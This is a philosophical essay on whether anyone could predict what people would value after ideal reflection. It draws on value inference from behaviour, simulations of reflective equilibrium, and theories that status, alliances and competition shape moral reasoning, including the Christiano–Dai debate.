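The three explanations fit every vote Ruth has cast, but they lead to very different predictions about ideal reflection. We can think of idealising her as keeping her values and giving her a perfect planner. If she votes out of habit and values nothing, a perfect planner could do anything. If she already values exactly what she does, reflection would change nothing. If she hates everything she does, she would stop doing all of it.

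Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation of Ruth is a single character. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their main argument is that describing someone's biases takes a lot of detail. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking of an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to explain why this seems to affect what they pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. This detail probably can't all come from the policy, because people's judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures, and their assessments of their own values vary with the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the explanation with reversed values is still about as simple as the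 sensible one.

People work out each other's motives all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few simple ones would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. But people's shared assumptions come from judging each other under ordinary conditions, and might not apply to someone who has reflected for a thousand years.

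We could look at how Ruth thinks as well as how she votes, as Yudkowsky did when he supposed that we could see Fred's hatred. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is only about behaviour, and a good enough brain scan would presumably rule out the idea that Ruth votes purely out of habit. But someone would still have to decide which processes in her brain count as wanting something and which count as mistakes. When Ruth likes a proposal more because a friend made it, she could be expressing a value or making an error, and a scan might look the same either way.

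### Assumptions that are slightly wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what someone wants from what they do. Researchers usually assume some link between values and behaviour, then ask how much they can infer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses three common assumptions. Two of these are that people always choose the best option, and that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. The formula for Ruth and Martin is a simple case of the second.

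Even if the assumption is correct, several reward functions may fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same amount to the value of every option doesn't change which one a person prefers. Skalse and Abate also describe work by Cao and colleagues (2021), who showed that combining observations from several environments can narrow the possibilities. Halving Ruth's payoff is a small example. Combining observations would not remove the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found, because their observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

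Ambiguity that is harmless now may also matter under idealised conditions. If we doubled Ruth's v and s and made her choices half as steady, she would vote exactly as she does now. So we can't tell from her votes whether she has weak convictions and chooses carefully, or strong convictions and chooses carelessly. But more time and less pressure would probably make people's choices steadier. If this doubled the effect of conviction on the vote, then without any payoff Ruth would back 98% of limits instead of 88%, and Martin 12% instead of 27%. A forecaster would have to know how much of the present inconsistency is carelessness that reflection would remove.

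The assumed link between values and behaviour may also be wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in this link can lead to very large errors in the values researchers infer. For instance, researchers often assume people discount the future at a steady rate, but psychologists have found that people give extra weight to what is immediate. Suppose that every month Ruth plans to read a long report on rents next month, and she never does. If we assume steady discounting, we may conclude that she doesn't care about rents. If we know that people put off unpleasant tasks, we may conclude that she does care and would read the report if she had enough time. We would then make opposite forecasts about her from the same behaviour.

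The observer may also be wrong about what the options were. Perhaps the council's chair only lets members choose between a strict limit and none, and Ruth would prefer a mild one. Skalse and Abate summarise work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic for the inference. They also report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found that inferred values became more accurate as the assumptions about behaviour did, so better psychology should help. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to remove all the errors, so they study how much error an inference can tolerate.

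### When the payoff has shaped the conviction

So far, Ruth's conviction has stayed the same when her payoff changed, but people may come to believe what they are rewarded for saying. Suppose Clare, a third member of the council, would have a conviction of −1 if nobody rewarded her for backing limits, but over the years her conviction has risen by the amount of her payoff. Her payoff is 1, so her conviction is now 0, and she backs 73% of limits, as the others do.

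If we halve Clare's payoff for a month, her conviction has no time to change. She backs 62% of limits, and from this we calculate that v is 0 and that she would back 50% without any payoff. This forecast would be correct for the first month without the payoff. But over the following years she would end up backing only 27%, because the payoff had been sustaining the conviction we treated as fixed, and without it her conviction would fall to −1.

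A longer trial would help. If we halved the payoff for several years, Clare's conviction would fall to −0.5 and she would back 50% of limits, and we would then correctly forecast 27%. So a trial has to last as long as convictions take to change, which for moral convictions could be most of a lifetime. Convictions may also outlast the reward for them. The employers in the American South seem to have kept an attitude that once protected herdsmen. If Clare kept her conviction in the same way, she would still back 62% of limits at the end of the long trial, and we would correctly forecast 50%. We couldn't tell from a short trial whether her conviction will fade or last.

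Economists call a similar problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who published it in 1976. Forecasters had measured how inflation and unemployment moved together under past policies, and had predicted the effects of new policies by assuming that this relationship would stay the same. But inflation had reduced unemployment partly because it took people by surprise. If a government regularly created inflation to keep unemployment down, people would come to expect it, and the old relationship would break down.

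Lucas's remedy was to base forecasts on what a new policy wouldn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. This is harder when predicting values, because idealised conditions might change a person's tastes. We would need something deeper that stays fixed, such as how quickly Clare's payoffs turn into convictions. Even that rate may depend on conditions, since someone who feels safe may be less ready to adopt her allies' opinions.

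Checking that the process stays the same runs into a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To apply what we learned in one setting to another, we have to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if we could learn that only by studying the second setting fully, we would no longer need to extrapolate. The problem is especially hard for ideal reflection, because nobody can study it at all.

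Steel's solution is to learn how the process works step by step, then compare only the steps where the settings are likely to differ. Clare, for instance, may have come to believe in the limits because she mostly hears her allies' arguments. We could check whether hearing other arguments changed the minds of councillors who moved to a different group. We wouldn't have to reproduce every feature of ideal reflection, but we would have to know which steps matter, and a step that makes no difference now could become important after a few centuries of thought.

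Physicists' experience with a related problem, how to justify simplified models, is somewhat encouraging. Luo and Chua (2026) argue in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* that physicists can justify such a model bit by bit, without comparing it with a complete description of the world. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later added it, and his theory reproduced Bohr's results for slow electrons and also predicted measurable fine details of the light that hydrogen emits. Someone predicting what people would value after ideal reflection could similarly remove distortions from ordinary deliberation one at a time, but would have no measurement to compare the prediction with.

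We could give a person the arguments and see what she makes of them, instead of using her votes to infer what she would conclude. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) describes how an analyst could test a model of someone's considered judgement this way. The analyst first asks whether she accepts that an argument supports a claim. He then offers the counterarguments he has found and checks whether she thinks his answers to them succeed, as his model predicts. If she does, he can conclude that the claim belongs to her considered judgement, but only by assuming that no argument he has left out would defeat one he has included. He could perhaps defend this assumption for a question about traffic in one town, but to predict what people would value after thousands of years of thought, he would have to assume that the arguments nobody has come up with yet don't matter.

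### A flawed capacity or poor conditions?

Even if we established that people make mistakes when they reason about what matters, we would still need to know whether better conditions would prevent those mistakes. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, her knowledge of the language, from her performance, what she actually says. For example, a tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar.

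In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen applied this distinction to reasoning. Psychologists had found that people make systematic mistakes about logic and probability, and some concluded that human beings are irrational. Cohen argued that no experiment could show that ordinary adults have a flawed competence for reasoning. He thought that the standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's intuitions, organised into a coherent system, and that an account of people's competence has to come from the same intuitions. If so, the competence can't fall short of the standards. Apparent mistakes must come from something else, such as inattention, misleading questions or a lack of training, or from experimenters applying the wrong standard.

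Cohen's argument is a version of reflective equilibrium. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) name him and Edward Stein among the philosophers who have discussed that method's place in the theory of rationality. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had already raised a serious difficulty for it in 1980. Many people expect a coin to come up heads after a run of tails, and some would probably accept this as a general rule if they thought about it. Their intuitions and principles would then fit together, but they would still be reasoning badly. A defender could reply that they should also consider probability theory. But then the standards no longer come only from ordinary people's intuitions, so a person's competence could fall short of those standards.

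The disagreement matters for predicting the results of ideal reflection. If people have a sound capacity for reasoning that poor conditions interfere with, their current mistakes are weak evidence of what they would conclude under better conditions. If the capacity itself is flawed, more time may only lead them to more elaborate versions of the same mistakes.

We could give people better conditions for reasoning. If a mistake disappears when they have an hour and a pencil, poor conditions probably caused it. If it persists, we learn less, because people may need a month, or may be unable to avoid it however long they have. Explaining the mistake to them makes the result harder to interpret, since we may be giving them a new capacity instead of helping them use the one they had. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study of this kind by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), who asked people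 to choose between gambles in a well-known puzzle about risk. People disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one answer. It isn't obvious whether their first or second answers better reflect their competence.

We can check answers in arithmetic. A realist about value can at least hope for a similar check, but a subjectivist can't call a value mistaken until she has decided which conditions count as good. This makes Cohen's distinction hard to apply to values, though it still helps with the factual and logical parts of moral reasoning.

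Some mistakes may also be a sensible way to save effort. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, judges reasoning by how well it uses limited time and energy, so a quick rule that sometimes fails can be better than a slow one that never does. A councillor who copies the votes of a well-informed friend may be using such a rule. On this view her capacity to reason is sound, but her present rules suit a shortage of time that ideal reflection would remove, and we can't tell from them what she would do without that shortage. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that we could recover people's values by treating their biases as efficient adaptations, because this would assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

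### Simulating reflective equilibrium

We could also model the process of reflection directly and see where different starting points lead. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned Rawls's method into a computer program. They represent a topic by a small set of sentences and their negations, with the valid arguments that connect them. A simulated person starts with commitments, the sentences she accepts. She may have no opinion on some sentences, and her commitments may contradict each other indirectly.

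The program then finds her the best theory for these commitments. A theory is a consistent set of principles, which are also sentences about the topic. Next, the program finds the best commitments for this theory, then the best theory for the new commitments, and so on until nothing changes. "Best" depends on a score with three parts:

- account: how closely the commitments match what follows from the theory
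- systematicity: how much follows from how few principles
- faithfulness: how many of the original commitments the person keeps

The researchers choose the weight of each part, and the weights add up to 1. They say a person has reached full equilibrium when her commitments are exactly what follows from her theory and no other combination of theory and commitments would score higher.

Freivogel (2023) gives an example in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*. A person accepts that a judge must not frame an innocent man to stop a riot that would kill five hostages. She also accepts that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but must not push a man in front of it to save the five. The principle that she must let five die if saving them means killing one person accounts for her commitments about framing and pushing, but contradicts her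 commitment about diverting the trolley. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong.

Other starting points can lead to more than one result. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person accepts five sentences. One principle explains some of them and contradicts another, and a rival principle does the same for a different selection. Both principles score equally well, so the program picks one at random. In the run they describe, the person also gives up a sentence that her final theory doesn't contradict, because it doesn't follow from her one principle and keeping it as a second principle would make the theory less systematic. With a different random choice, she would have kept this sentence and rejected others. Critics of reflective equilibrium have long suspected that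 it can be path-dependent in this way.

Freivogel ran the program on 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each to see how common such splits are. He gave each topic two random sets of starting commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points. Just over half of these, 13,621, led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to only one. For 2,444 topics, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, and the two equilibria were the same for 27% of those topics.

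Two people could disagree on some points and still have compatible views, as long as their commitments could be combined without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Reflection therefore brought people closer together, but usually not to the same view. How much they agreed also depended on the weights.

| Weights: account, systematicity, faithfulness | One starting point leads to one end | Two starting points lead to the same end | Ends are compatible |
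|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 57% |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 31% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 30% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 23% |

In these simulations, people who care a lot about simple, powerful theories agree more often than people who hold tightly to their original commitments. The two groups differ in how they choose between a simple principle and a strong intuition, a choice that full information couldn't settle. Both members of a simulated pair always have the same weights and accept the same arguments. Real people differ in both respects, so they would presumably agree less.

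Freivogel also tried every possible starting point for 30 topics. Each topic has seven sentences, which a person can accept, reject or leave open, so there are 2,186 starting points, excluding the one with no opinions. On a typical topic, those that reached full equilibrium ended in only about 22 different views. A forecaster who knew a topic's arguments could therefore rule out most views without knowing anything about the person. However, in all 30 topics, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so the arguments alone don't show what everyone would reject. Freivogel's starting points include every consistent-looking combination of opinions, and real people may start from a narrower range. Few have ever been in favour of torturing cats, for example. If the range is narrower, we may still be able to predict that everyone would reject some things, even though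 a random starting point could lead someone to accept them.

Seven sentences are very few. A realistic topic might have a hundred, which would allow about 5 × 10^47 positions. Freivogel expects more ties and more end points on such topics. The results also depend on exactly how the researchers write the program. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) compared four versions in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, but drew no general conclusion about which works best because the versions' behaviour varied so much with the set-up. In some versions, a tiny change in the weights makes a large difference. *The Tipping Line of Linear Model Variants*, an appendix to their report, proves that when faithfulness has more weight than account, the best-scoring commitments stay as faithful as possible to the original ones. When account has more weight, the best-scoring state is always a full equilibrium.

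In Beisbart and colleagues' program, reflection also always ends, because the number of possible states is finite and the score never falls. An online comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, raises the possibility that a real person could move between several views forever as she goes back over old arguments. We can't estimate how likely this is from the simulations, because their design excludes it.

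The simulation in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) is closer to how philosophers work, and it produces less agreement. Its simulated people come across cases one at a time instead of knowing them all in advance. When a case conflicts with a person's principle, she can ignore her intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or allow it more exceptions. All four responses are legitimate, so two people with the same principles and intuitions can respond differently to one case and end up far apart. Giving everyone the same intuitions, the same starting principles or the same way of resolving conflicts limited the disagreement, but people could still diverge.

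The simulated people in both programs mostly think alone. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree as much as they do because their members influence each other. Some of that influence comes from good arguments, which would remain under ideal reflection, and some comes from the wish to stay on good terms with friends. If that wish explains most of the agreement, people who reflected without social pressure might agree less than they do now.

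## Theories of why people argue: status, allies and resources

In "Decoupling deliberation from competition", Paul Christiano proposed that people should work out what they want separately from their struggle for money and power. Wei Dai replied in 2021 that people now think and speak largely because they need to signal intelligence, loyalty, wealth and other good qualities, which bring them status, careers, allies and mates. He couldn't picture what their discussions would be like without that need, and he didn't know how to extrapolate to such a world from how well people had deliberated in the past.

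Social rewards affected which way Ruth and Martin voted, so with enough data we could hope to subtract that effect and see what was left. Dai also asks why anyone takes part in the first place. Suppose Martin reads traffic reports only because he likes to seem well informed. If nobody cared about that, he might stop reading them. We couldn't then work out his opinion on building limits by removing a bias from his present one.

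### Thinking in peace while the contest continues

Christiano expects competition to speed up, especially as AI systems begin to compete on people's behalf, and he fears that people will end up with whatever ideologies spread most easily. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who could pause their contest until they know what they want. But a real pause would have to stop both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. So he suggests decoupling, which means keeping the outcome of deliberation from depending on who is winning the competition.

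Rivals can already, to some extent, compete now and reflect later, although years of competing will have changed them by then. Christiano thinks AI systems could make this much easier if they reliably did what their owners intended. Alice's and Bob's systems would earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owners safe. Alice and Bob would meanwhile have time to think, and would eventually tell the systems what to do with everything the systems had gained.

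Christiano doesn't expect this to work completely, mainly because of persuasion. Alice and Bob need to talk, since each knows things the other doesn't. But any conversation gives Bob a chance to mislead Alice or play on her fears, and gives both of them a reason to become cleverer quickly to manipulate the other. They could think separately for a long time, but then they couldn't learn from each other, and either might come back hostile. They could also agree not to manipulate each other, but Dai points out that someone would first have to define manipulation, and that almost nobody is working on this.

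The balance of power is another difficulty, because deliberation is partly negotiation. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and would otherwise get nothing, they should take 50 each. If Alice becomes more powerful and could get 40 on her own, her share x should maximise (x − 40)(100 − x), which gives her 70. The agreement changes even though neither of them has changed their mind about anything.

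Before either knew who would win, both might have promised to treat the loser well. Christiano worries that they will talk too slowly to agree on this before the winner becomes obvious. He suggests, without much confidence, that they could hide the result from themselves until they had agreed.

Caution may also slow people down. Someone who wants to be sure that her AI systems, and the systems they design, will always share her values has to spend time checking, so a rival who doesn't care what his successors value can expand faster. If the difference in speed is large, the people who take the most care over their values will lose ground, and competition will keep shaping which values survive even when everyone has an AI system to compete for them.

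Christiano also admits that competition does some good. Alice may decide she doesn't care what happens to her resources and never think about it. Bob's community may reason so badly that it reaches insane conclusions, and Charlie may be so careless that he eventually drives himself mad. At present such people tend to lose influence to others who are more careful. If everyone's share were guaranteed, we could only wait for them to "snap out of it". Christiano still favours decoupling on balance, but he would like to keep some of the discipline through safer contests, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

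### Arguing in order to persuade

In "Why do humans reason?" (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. A speaker gains from being believed, but listeners who believed everything would soon be exploited, so listeners learn to ask for reasons. If this argumentative theory is right, we should expect people to be biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, because a speaker wants a case for her own side and can improve it if someone objects. We should expect them to be more demanding when they assess someone else's arguments.

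Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues in 2016. They had people solve simple logical problems and explain their answers, then judge explanations attributed to other people, one of which was actually their own. Among those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when their original answer was wrong. So people seem able to recognise their own bad arguments when they think someone else made them.

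These problems had correct answers, and nobody's friendships depended on them. When people have a strong political stake in a question, they often find fault even with good arguments from the other side. The evolutionary claim is also hard to test, because reasoning is obviously useful to someone alone, for example when planning a journey. People may have a general ability to reason and put less effort into criticising what they already believe.

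The experiment bears on ideal reflection even without the evolutionary story. If people reason badly about their own views and better about other people's, someone who reflected alone for a thousand years might mostly produce a very thorough defence of what she thought at the start. She would do better with people who disagreed with her, but it isn't clear that they would have to be competing with her for anything. A friend who sincerely disagreed might do just as well, and decoupling would leave that friend free to argue.

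### Motives people hide

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue more broadly that people often act for selfish reasons, but social norms forbid many of these, and other people are good at noticing them. They think people therefore evolved to hide some motives even from themselves, since it is easier to convince others that you have a noble motive if you believe it yourself. In conversation, they point out, people compete to speak, whereas people who talked mainly to exchange information would be keen to listen and would keep track of who owed them something interesting. Simler and Hanson suggest that speakers are showing how much they know, and so how useful they would be as allies.

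Much of Simler and Hanson's evidence consists of cases where people's behaviour doesn't fit its official purpose. In the 1970s and early 1980s, for example, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned American families to different health insurance plans. Spending on medicine was about 45% higher for families with free care than for those who had to pay most of the cost themselves, but they were on average hardly any healthier, apart from some groups such as poor people with high blood pressure. Simler and Hanson think that people use medicine partly to show that they care about each other. But the families may just have overestimated what doctors could do for them, and we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

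A 1982 study of peer review is closer to deliberation. The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious departments, replaced the names and institutions with obscure invented ones, and sent the articles back to the journals that had already published them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in method. The result may show that reviewing is unreliable more than that reviewers respond to an author's status. These journals rejected about 80% of everything they received, so if decisions were mostly luck, we would expect them to reject about seven of the nine.

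Critics can fairly complain that a hidden motive will fit almost any behaviour. Simler and Hanson also have to distinguish why curiosity evolved from what motivates people now. Curious people may have left more descendants because knowledge made them attractive allies, but they could still simply be curious. Martin will keep reading traffic reports after everyone stops admiring him for it if he is curious, but not if he is responding to the admiration. Dai's objection is much stronger if most people are responding to admiration, and evidence about why curiosity evolved doesn't show how many are.

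### Choosing allies and choosing sides

David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton apply a similar idea to politics in "Strange Bedfellows" (2023). They argue that people's political opinions come from their alliances rather than from a few deep values. People ally with those who resemble them, share their friends and enemies, or depend on them. They defend these allies by excusing what the allies do wrong, exaggerating what others have done to them, and attributing their successes to merit and their failures to circumstances. The resulting opinions may be inconsistent, because people form each one in response to whatever accusation or grievance comes up.

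A study by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues (2014) fits this well. Conservatives usually approve of obedience more than liberals do, but the study found that this difference depended on who was giving the orders, so it may not reflect a deep difference in values. The two groups agreed about obeying an ideologically neutral authority, such as an office manager, and liberals approved of obedience more than conservatives did when the authority was an environmentalist.

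The theory has trouble explaining where the alliances come from. People often choose friends because of values they already share, and in those cases we can't treat the friendship as the cause of the values. Some people also leave a political party over a moral question and lose most of their friends. Pinsof and his colleagues would have to explain why anyone does this, or say that such people are joining new allies. The theory also explains less about opinions that nearly everyone shares, such as that it is wrong to torture cats.

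If alliances do hold a set of opinions together, we should expect those opinions to become less correlated when the alliances stop mattering. The councillor's support for the building limit might no longer go with her views on schools or taxes. Forecasters who predict one opinion from another would then lose much of their evidence, even if every opinion had some conviction behind it.

In "A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality" (2013), Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argue that people make moral judgements about quarrels that don't involve them because bystanders need a way to choose sides. If everyone backs the more powerful person, the powerful can bully whomever they like. If everyone backs their own friends, the group may split into two large camps and have a damaging fight. But if bystanders side against whoever broke a known rule, most of them end up on the same side, and the fight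 is short.

If ten bystanders to a quarrel each pick a side based on whom they happen to like, with equal chances of joining either, they will all choose the same side only about once in 500 quarrels. On average, nearly four of the ten will be on the smaller side. If they instead all know the same rule and apply it to the same facts, they will all choose the same side.

On this theory, the bystanders need a rule that everyone can recognise, and it matters less whether the rule does any good. DeScioli and Kurzban think this explains why people often condemn an action even when it would clearly help more people than it harmed. In 2012, Kurzban, DeScioli and Daniel Fein asked people about killing one person to save five. People were more willing to do it if all six were their brothers than if all six were strangers, but many still said it would be wrong. Their concern for their brothers and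 their moral judgement seem to be at least partly separate.

*Resource Rational Contractualism*, a paper on moral psychology, describes a much more widely held view. People have competing interests, and morality helps settle them, ideally through arrangements everyone would have accepted in an idealised bargaining process. This view explains why moral rules are so similar across societies, which DeScioli and Kurzban find harder to explain. When Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) searched ethnographic records from 60 societies, they found that people almost always approved of helping relatives, returning favours, respecting property and a few other forms of cooperation. If bystanders needed only some rule, whatever its content, we would expect more variety. DeScioli and Kurzban could reply that people find it easier to agree on a rule that benefits most of them.

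On the bargaining view, a forecaster could try to calculate what people would agree to, but the answer depends on what each person could get without a deal, as in Alice and Bob's bargain. The forecaster would have to decide whether to assume people's actual power, equal power, or something else, which is itself a moral question.

### If the competition ended

These theories are compatible with three hypotheses about how competition affects deliberation. Competition may distort people's reasoning, make it more disciplined, or partly constitute what they value, meaning that some of their values wouldn't exist or make sense without it. The hypotheses lead to different predictions about what would happen if people no longer had to compete.

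| What competition does | What happens when it ends | What we might see if it became weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Distorts reasoning | People reason better and give up views they held for gain | Fewer factual errors, and opinions that depend less on friends |
| Disciplines reasoning | People check their thinking less, and their standards drift or decay | More factual errors, increasing over the years |
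| Partly constitutes values | Some aims change or lose their point | About as many errors, but people care about different things or start new contests |

More than one of these theories can be true of the same person. Martin's voters may have biased him towards the limits, while his opponents on the council forced him to get his figures right. He may also love winning a debate for its own sake. If we removed all these influences at once, he might become fairer, more careless and bored. A test that measured only whether his opinion of the limits had changed would miss most of these changes.

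Pinsof and his colleagues give us reason to expect distortion, since defending allies is rarely a good way to find the truth. Mercier and Sperber also describe a distortion, because speakers favour their own side, but listeners limit it by holding them to account. DeScioli and Kurzban's theory raises the possibility that some moral rules would lose their purpose if bystanders never had to choose sides. People might then stop caring about rules that had been useful only for choosing sides, or they might go on caring out of habit.

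Dai asks whether people deliberate as well as they do only because of competition, which he thinks helped to spread the standards of reasoning that came out of the European Enlightenment. He suggests that these standards might decay because people use beliefs partly as they use clothes, to show what sort of person they are. Fashions in clothes drift at random, and he suspects that fashions in reasoning do too. In the past, some groups happened to adopt effective standards and gained influence over others. Without this kind of competition, nothing obvious would correct the drift. He adds that new technology, such as cable news and social media, can also disrupt standards without anyone intending it.

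Competition for status, allies and resources may have kept people's views close together, as the shared landmark did for the two random walkers. If so, people today might agree much more than they would after reflecting without that competition. However, competition would pull their views toward whatever helps them win. Those views may be close to the truth about traffic, since a town is worse off when its forecasts are wrong, but it is less clear why they should be close to the truth about what matters.

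Dai and Christiano disagree mostly about how much is at stake. Dai expects the future to lose "easily" more than half of its potential value to bad deliberation. Christiano guesses that 10% will be lost through easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and a further 10% through hard ones. He thinks competitive discipline might prevent half of the easy failures but few of the hard ones, so on his figures ending competition would lose about 5% of the potential value through worse deliberation. Neither derives his numbers from anything. Christiano still considers the problem about as important as making AI systems do what people intend, and thinks it gets between a tenth and a hundredth of the effort.

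Dai and Christiano also read the evidence differently. Dai describes deterioration he has seen himself, including people who judge an argument by the speaker's race or sex, and others, some of them close to him, who became certain that an American election had been stolen using hacked machines. He doesn't claim to have evidence that such changes are permanent, since nobody can observe the distant future. Christiano sees little sign that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He adds that violence or insecure property plays an essential part in many of the cases where societies go badly backwards, and his arrangement would remove both. He worries more that people will use AI systems to lock in a mistaken view before they have had time to reconsider, and he would consider restricting some binding commitments to prevent this.

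Dai's examples don't support the discipline hypothesis very well. Those people were living through fierce political competition, which failed to correct them and may even have made them worse, as we would expect if competition distorts reasoning. Dai can reply that only certain kinds of competition help, such as competition between countries that have to stay rich and safe. That seems plausible, but then we can't predict the effect of ending competition in general. Christiano's reply is also incomplete, because Dai asked what would make nearly everyone eventually give up the bad ideas they had talked themselves into, and security and free time don't obviously do this.

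### Professed values and real ones

Dai developed the idea further in "Morality is Scary", a December 2021 post that draws on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*. Some people, including many moral philosophers, suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way to something better. Dai thinks most people instead take their morality from whatever earns respect in their group, which has led people to commit atrocities with a clear conscience. Part of him is therefore more afraid of many futures in which AI systems faithfully serve human values than of one in which a machine wipes out all life.

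In the discussion he gave an example that matters for any plan to help people reflect. Someone might ask an AI system to make her a more moral person, and mean partly that she wants fewer doubts about what she already believes. The system could do exactly as she asked without her ever reflecting. Christiano's friendlier conditions would give her time and safety, but they wouldn't make her want to reflect.

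The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that Dai was wrong to divide people into two kinds. She thinks nearly everyone's morality comes from something like a status game, and philosophers just belong to a group that awards status for different things. But in her view these games affect only the values people profess. She believes people's real values are largely genetic and don't change, and include some concern for other people, though much more for some than for others. She admitted that she had not written out her reasons for believing this.

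If Kosoy is right, prediction becomes easier in one way, because reflection would reveal values people already have. A forecaster would still have to find them. Kosoy defines a person's values as those that make the person seem most like a rational agent. But one of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations is that Ruth values doing exactly what she does. This makes her seem perfectly rational, so the definition needs some way to exclude it.

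The Mormons who came to disapprove of polygamy are also evidence against a clean separation between real and professed values. Their disapproval seems to have been sincere, and their genes can't have changed much in that time. Kosoy could say that their real values had always been about something more basic, such as belonging to a respected community. But many ways of life could satisfy that value, so we would then know much less about what they would approve of after reflection.

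Asking people whether status motivates their moral views wouldn't help much. Dai has since pointed out that talking about status tends to lower the speaker's own, and nobody wants to admit to holding a moral view to gain status. He thinks this is why people ignore the role of status in morality, and that they may keep ignoring it however much progress philosophers make.

Status may also be something people really want, not just a reason to pretend to want other things. An online essay, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argues that a person who wants status and sex will leave more descendants than an equally clever person who directly tries to leave as many as possible. If so, evolution would have favored people who want status for itself. The essay suggests that this desire may also lead people to become very good at an obscure hobby or play the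 hero in a computer game. But it acknowledges that we may be calling "status" whatever people turned out to want.

People who want status for itself won't lose the desire when they become safe and rich. They may well start new contests over who is the wisest or the most sincere. Not everyone can have high status, because it requires someone else's to be lower. When Dai asked Kosoy to describe her ideal world, she included high status and an especially important role for herself, though she had low confidence in the whole description. An AI system could give each person a private world full of artificial admirers, but Dai wasn't reassured by the thought of people creating inferiors to lord it over.

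Dai raised the same issue with Joe Carlsmith. He described morality as a tool for cooperation, a weapon against rivals and a game for gaining status, and asked whether we should imagine our idealised selves in a world where it still has these uses. Carlsmith thinks this is up to each of us. He tends to picture his idealised self as a ghost who can look at many possible worlds but stands outside society. The ghost starts out wanting status as much as Carlsmith does, but has no ordinary way to get it. It could try to impress imaginary equals, or win status for the Carlsmith it left behind. But he expects it would gradually lose interest in this, because from outside it could see that Carlsmith was one creature among a great many.

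Dai wasn't persuaded, and asked why he should imagine his own idealised self like that. Carlsmith's expectation seems a reasonable guess about himself, but someone else's ghost might mind more than ever that nobody had recognised its talents. And if we put the ghost outside society because we think it will care less about status there, we have already assumed that caring less is an improvement. Someone who values her standing among her friends could reasonably refuse to let such a ghost speak for her.

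### Does a competitive origin discredit a value?

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that a person should give up a value if she learns that she holds it only because it helped her ancestors compete. Guy Kahane (2011) breaks such arguments into two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that evolution explains why we have a certain belief about value. The second is that evolution doesn't track the truth about value, so it would have given us the belief whether or not it was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, though it might still be true by luck.

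Sharon Street used this reasoning against moral realism in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, such as the survival of their children. If this influence had nothing to do with the independent truth about value, as a realist could say, it would be a remarkable coincidence for our values to be anywhere near that truth, like reaching Bermuda by letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist could instead say that our ancestors survived because they recognised the truth. Street thinks biology has a better explanation, which is that parents who cared about their children had more surviving descendants, whether or not there was any truth to recognise.

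Realists often reply that people can correct their inherited values by reflecting on them. Street answers that when we examine one value we have to rely on others, and evolution influenced those too. This matters for anyone who hopes that ideal reflection will lead to the truth, because more time would let a person compare her values with each other more thoroughly, but not with anything outside them.

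Street herself concludes that realism is false. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, a value's origin can't show that it is mistaken. Kahane argues more generally that debunking arguments threaten a person's values only if she thinks those values are supposed to match something independent of her attitudes. An idealising subjectivist can learn that parental love helped her ancestors to compete, and go on loving her children without thinking that love mistaken.

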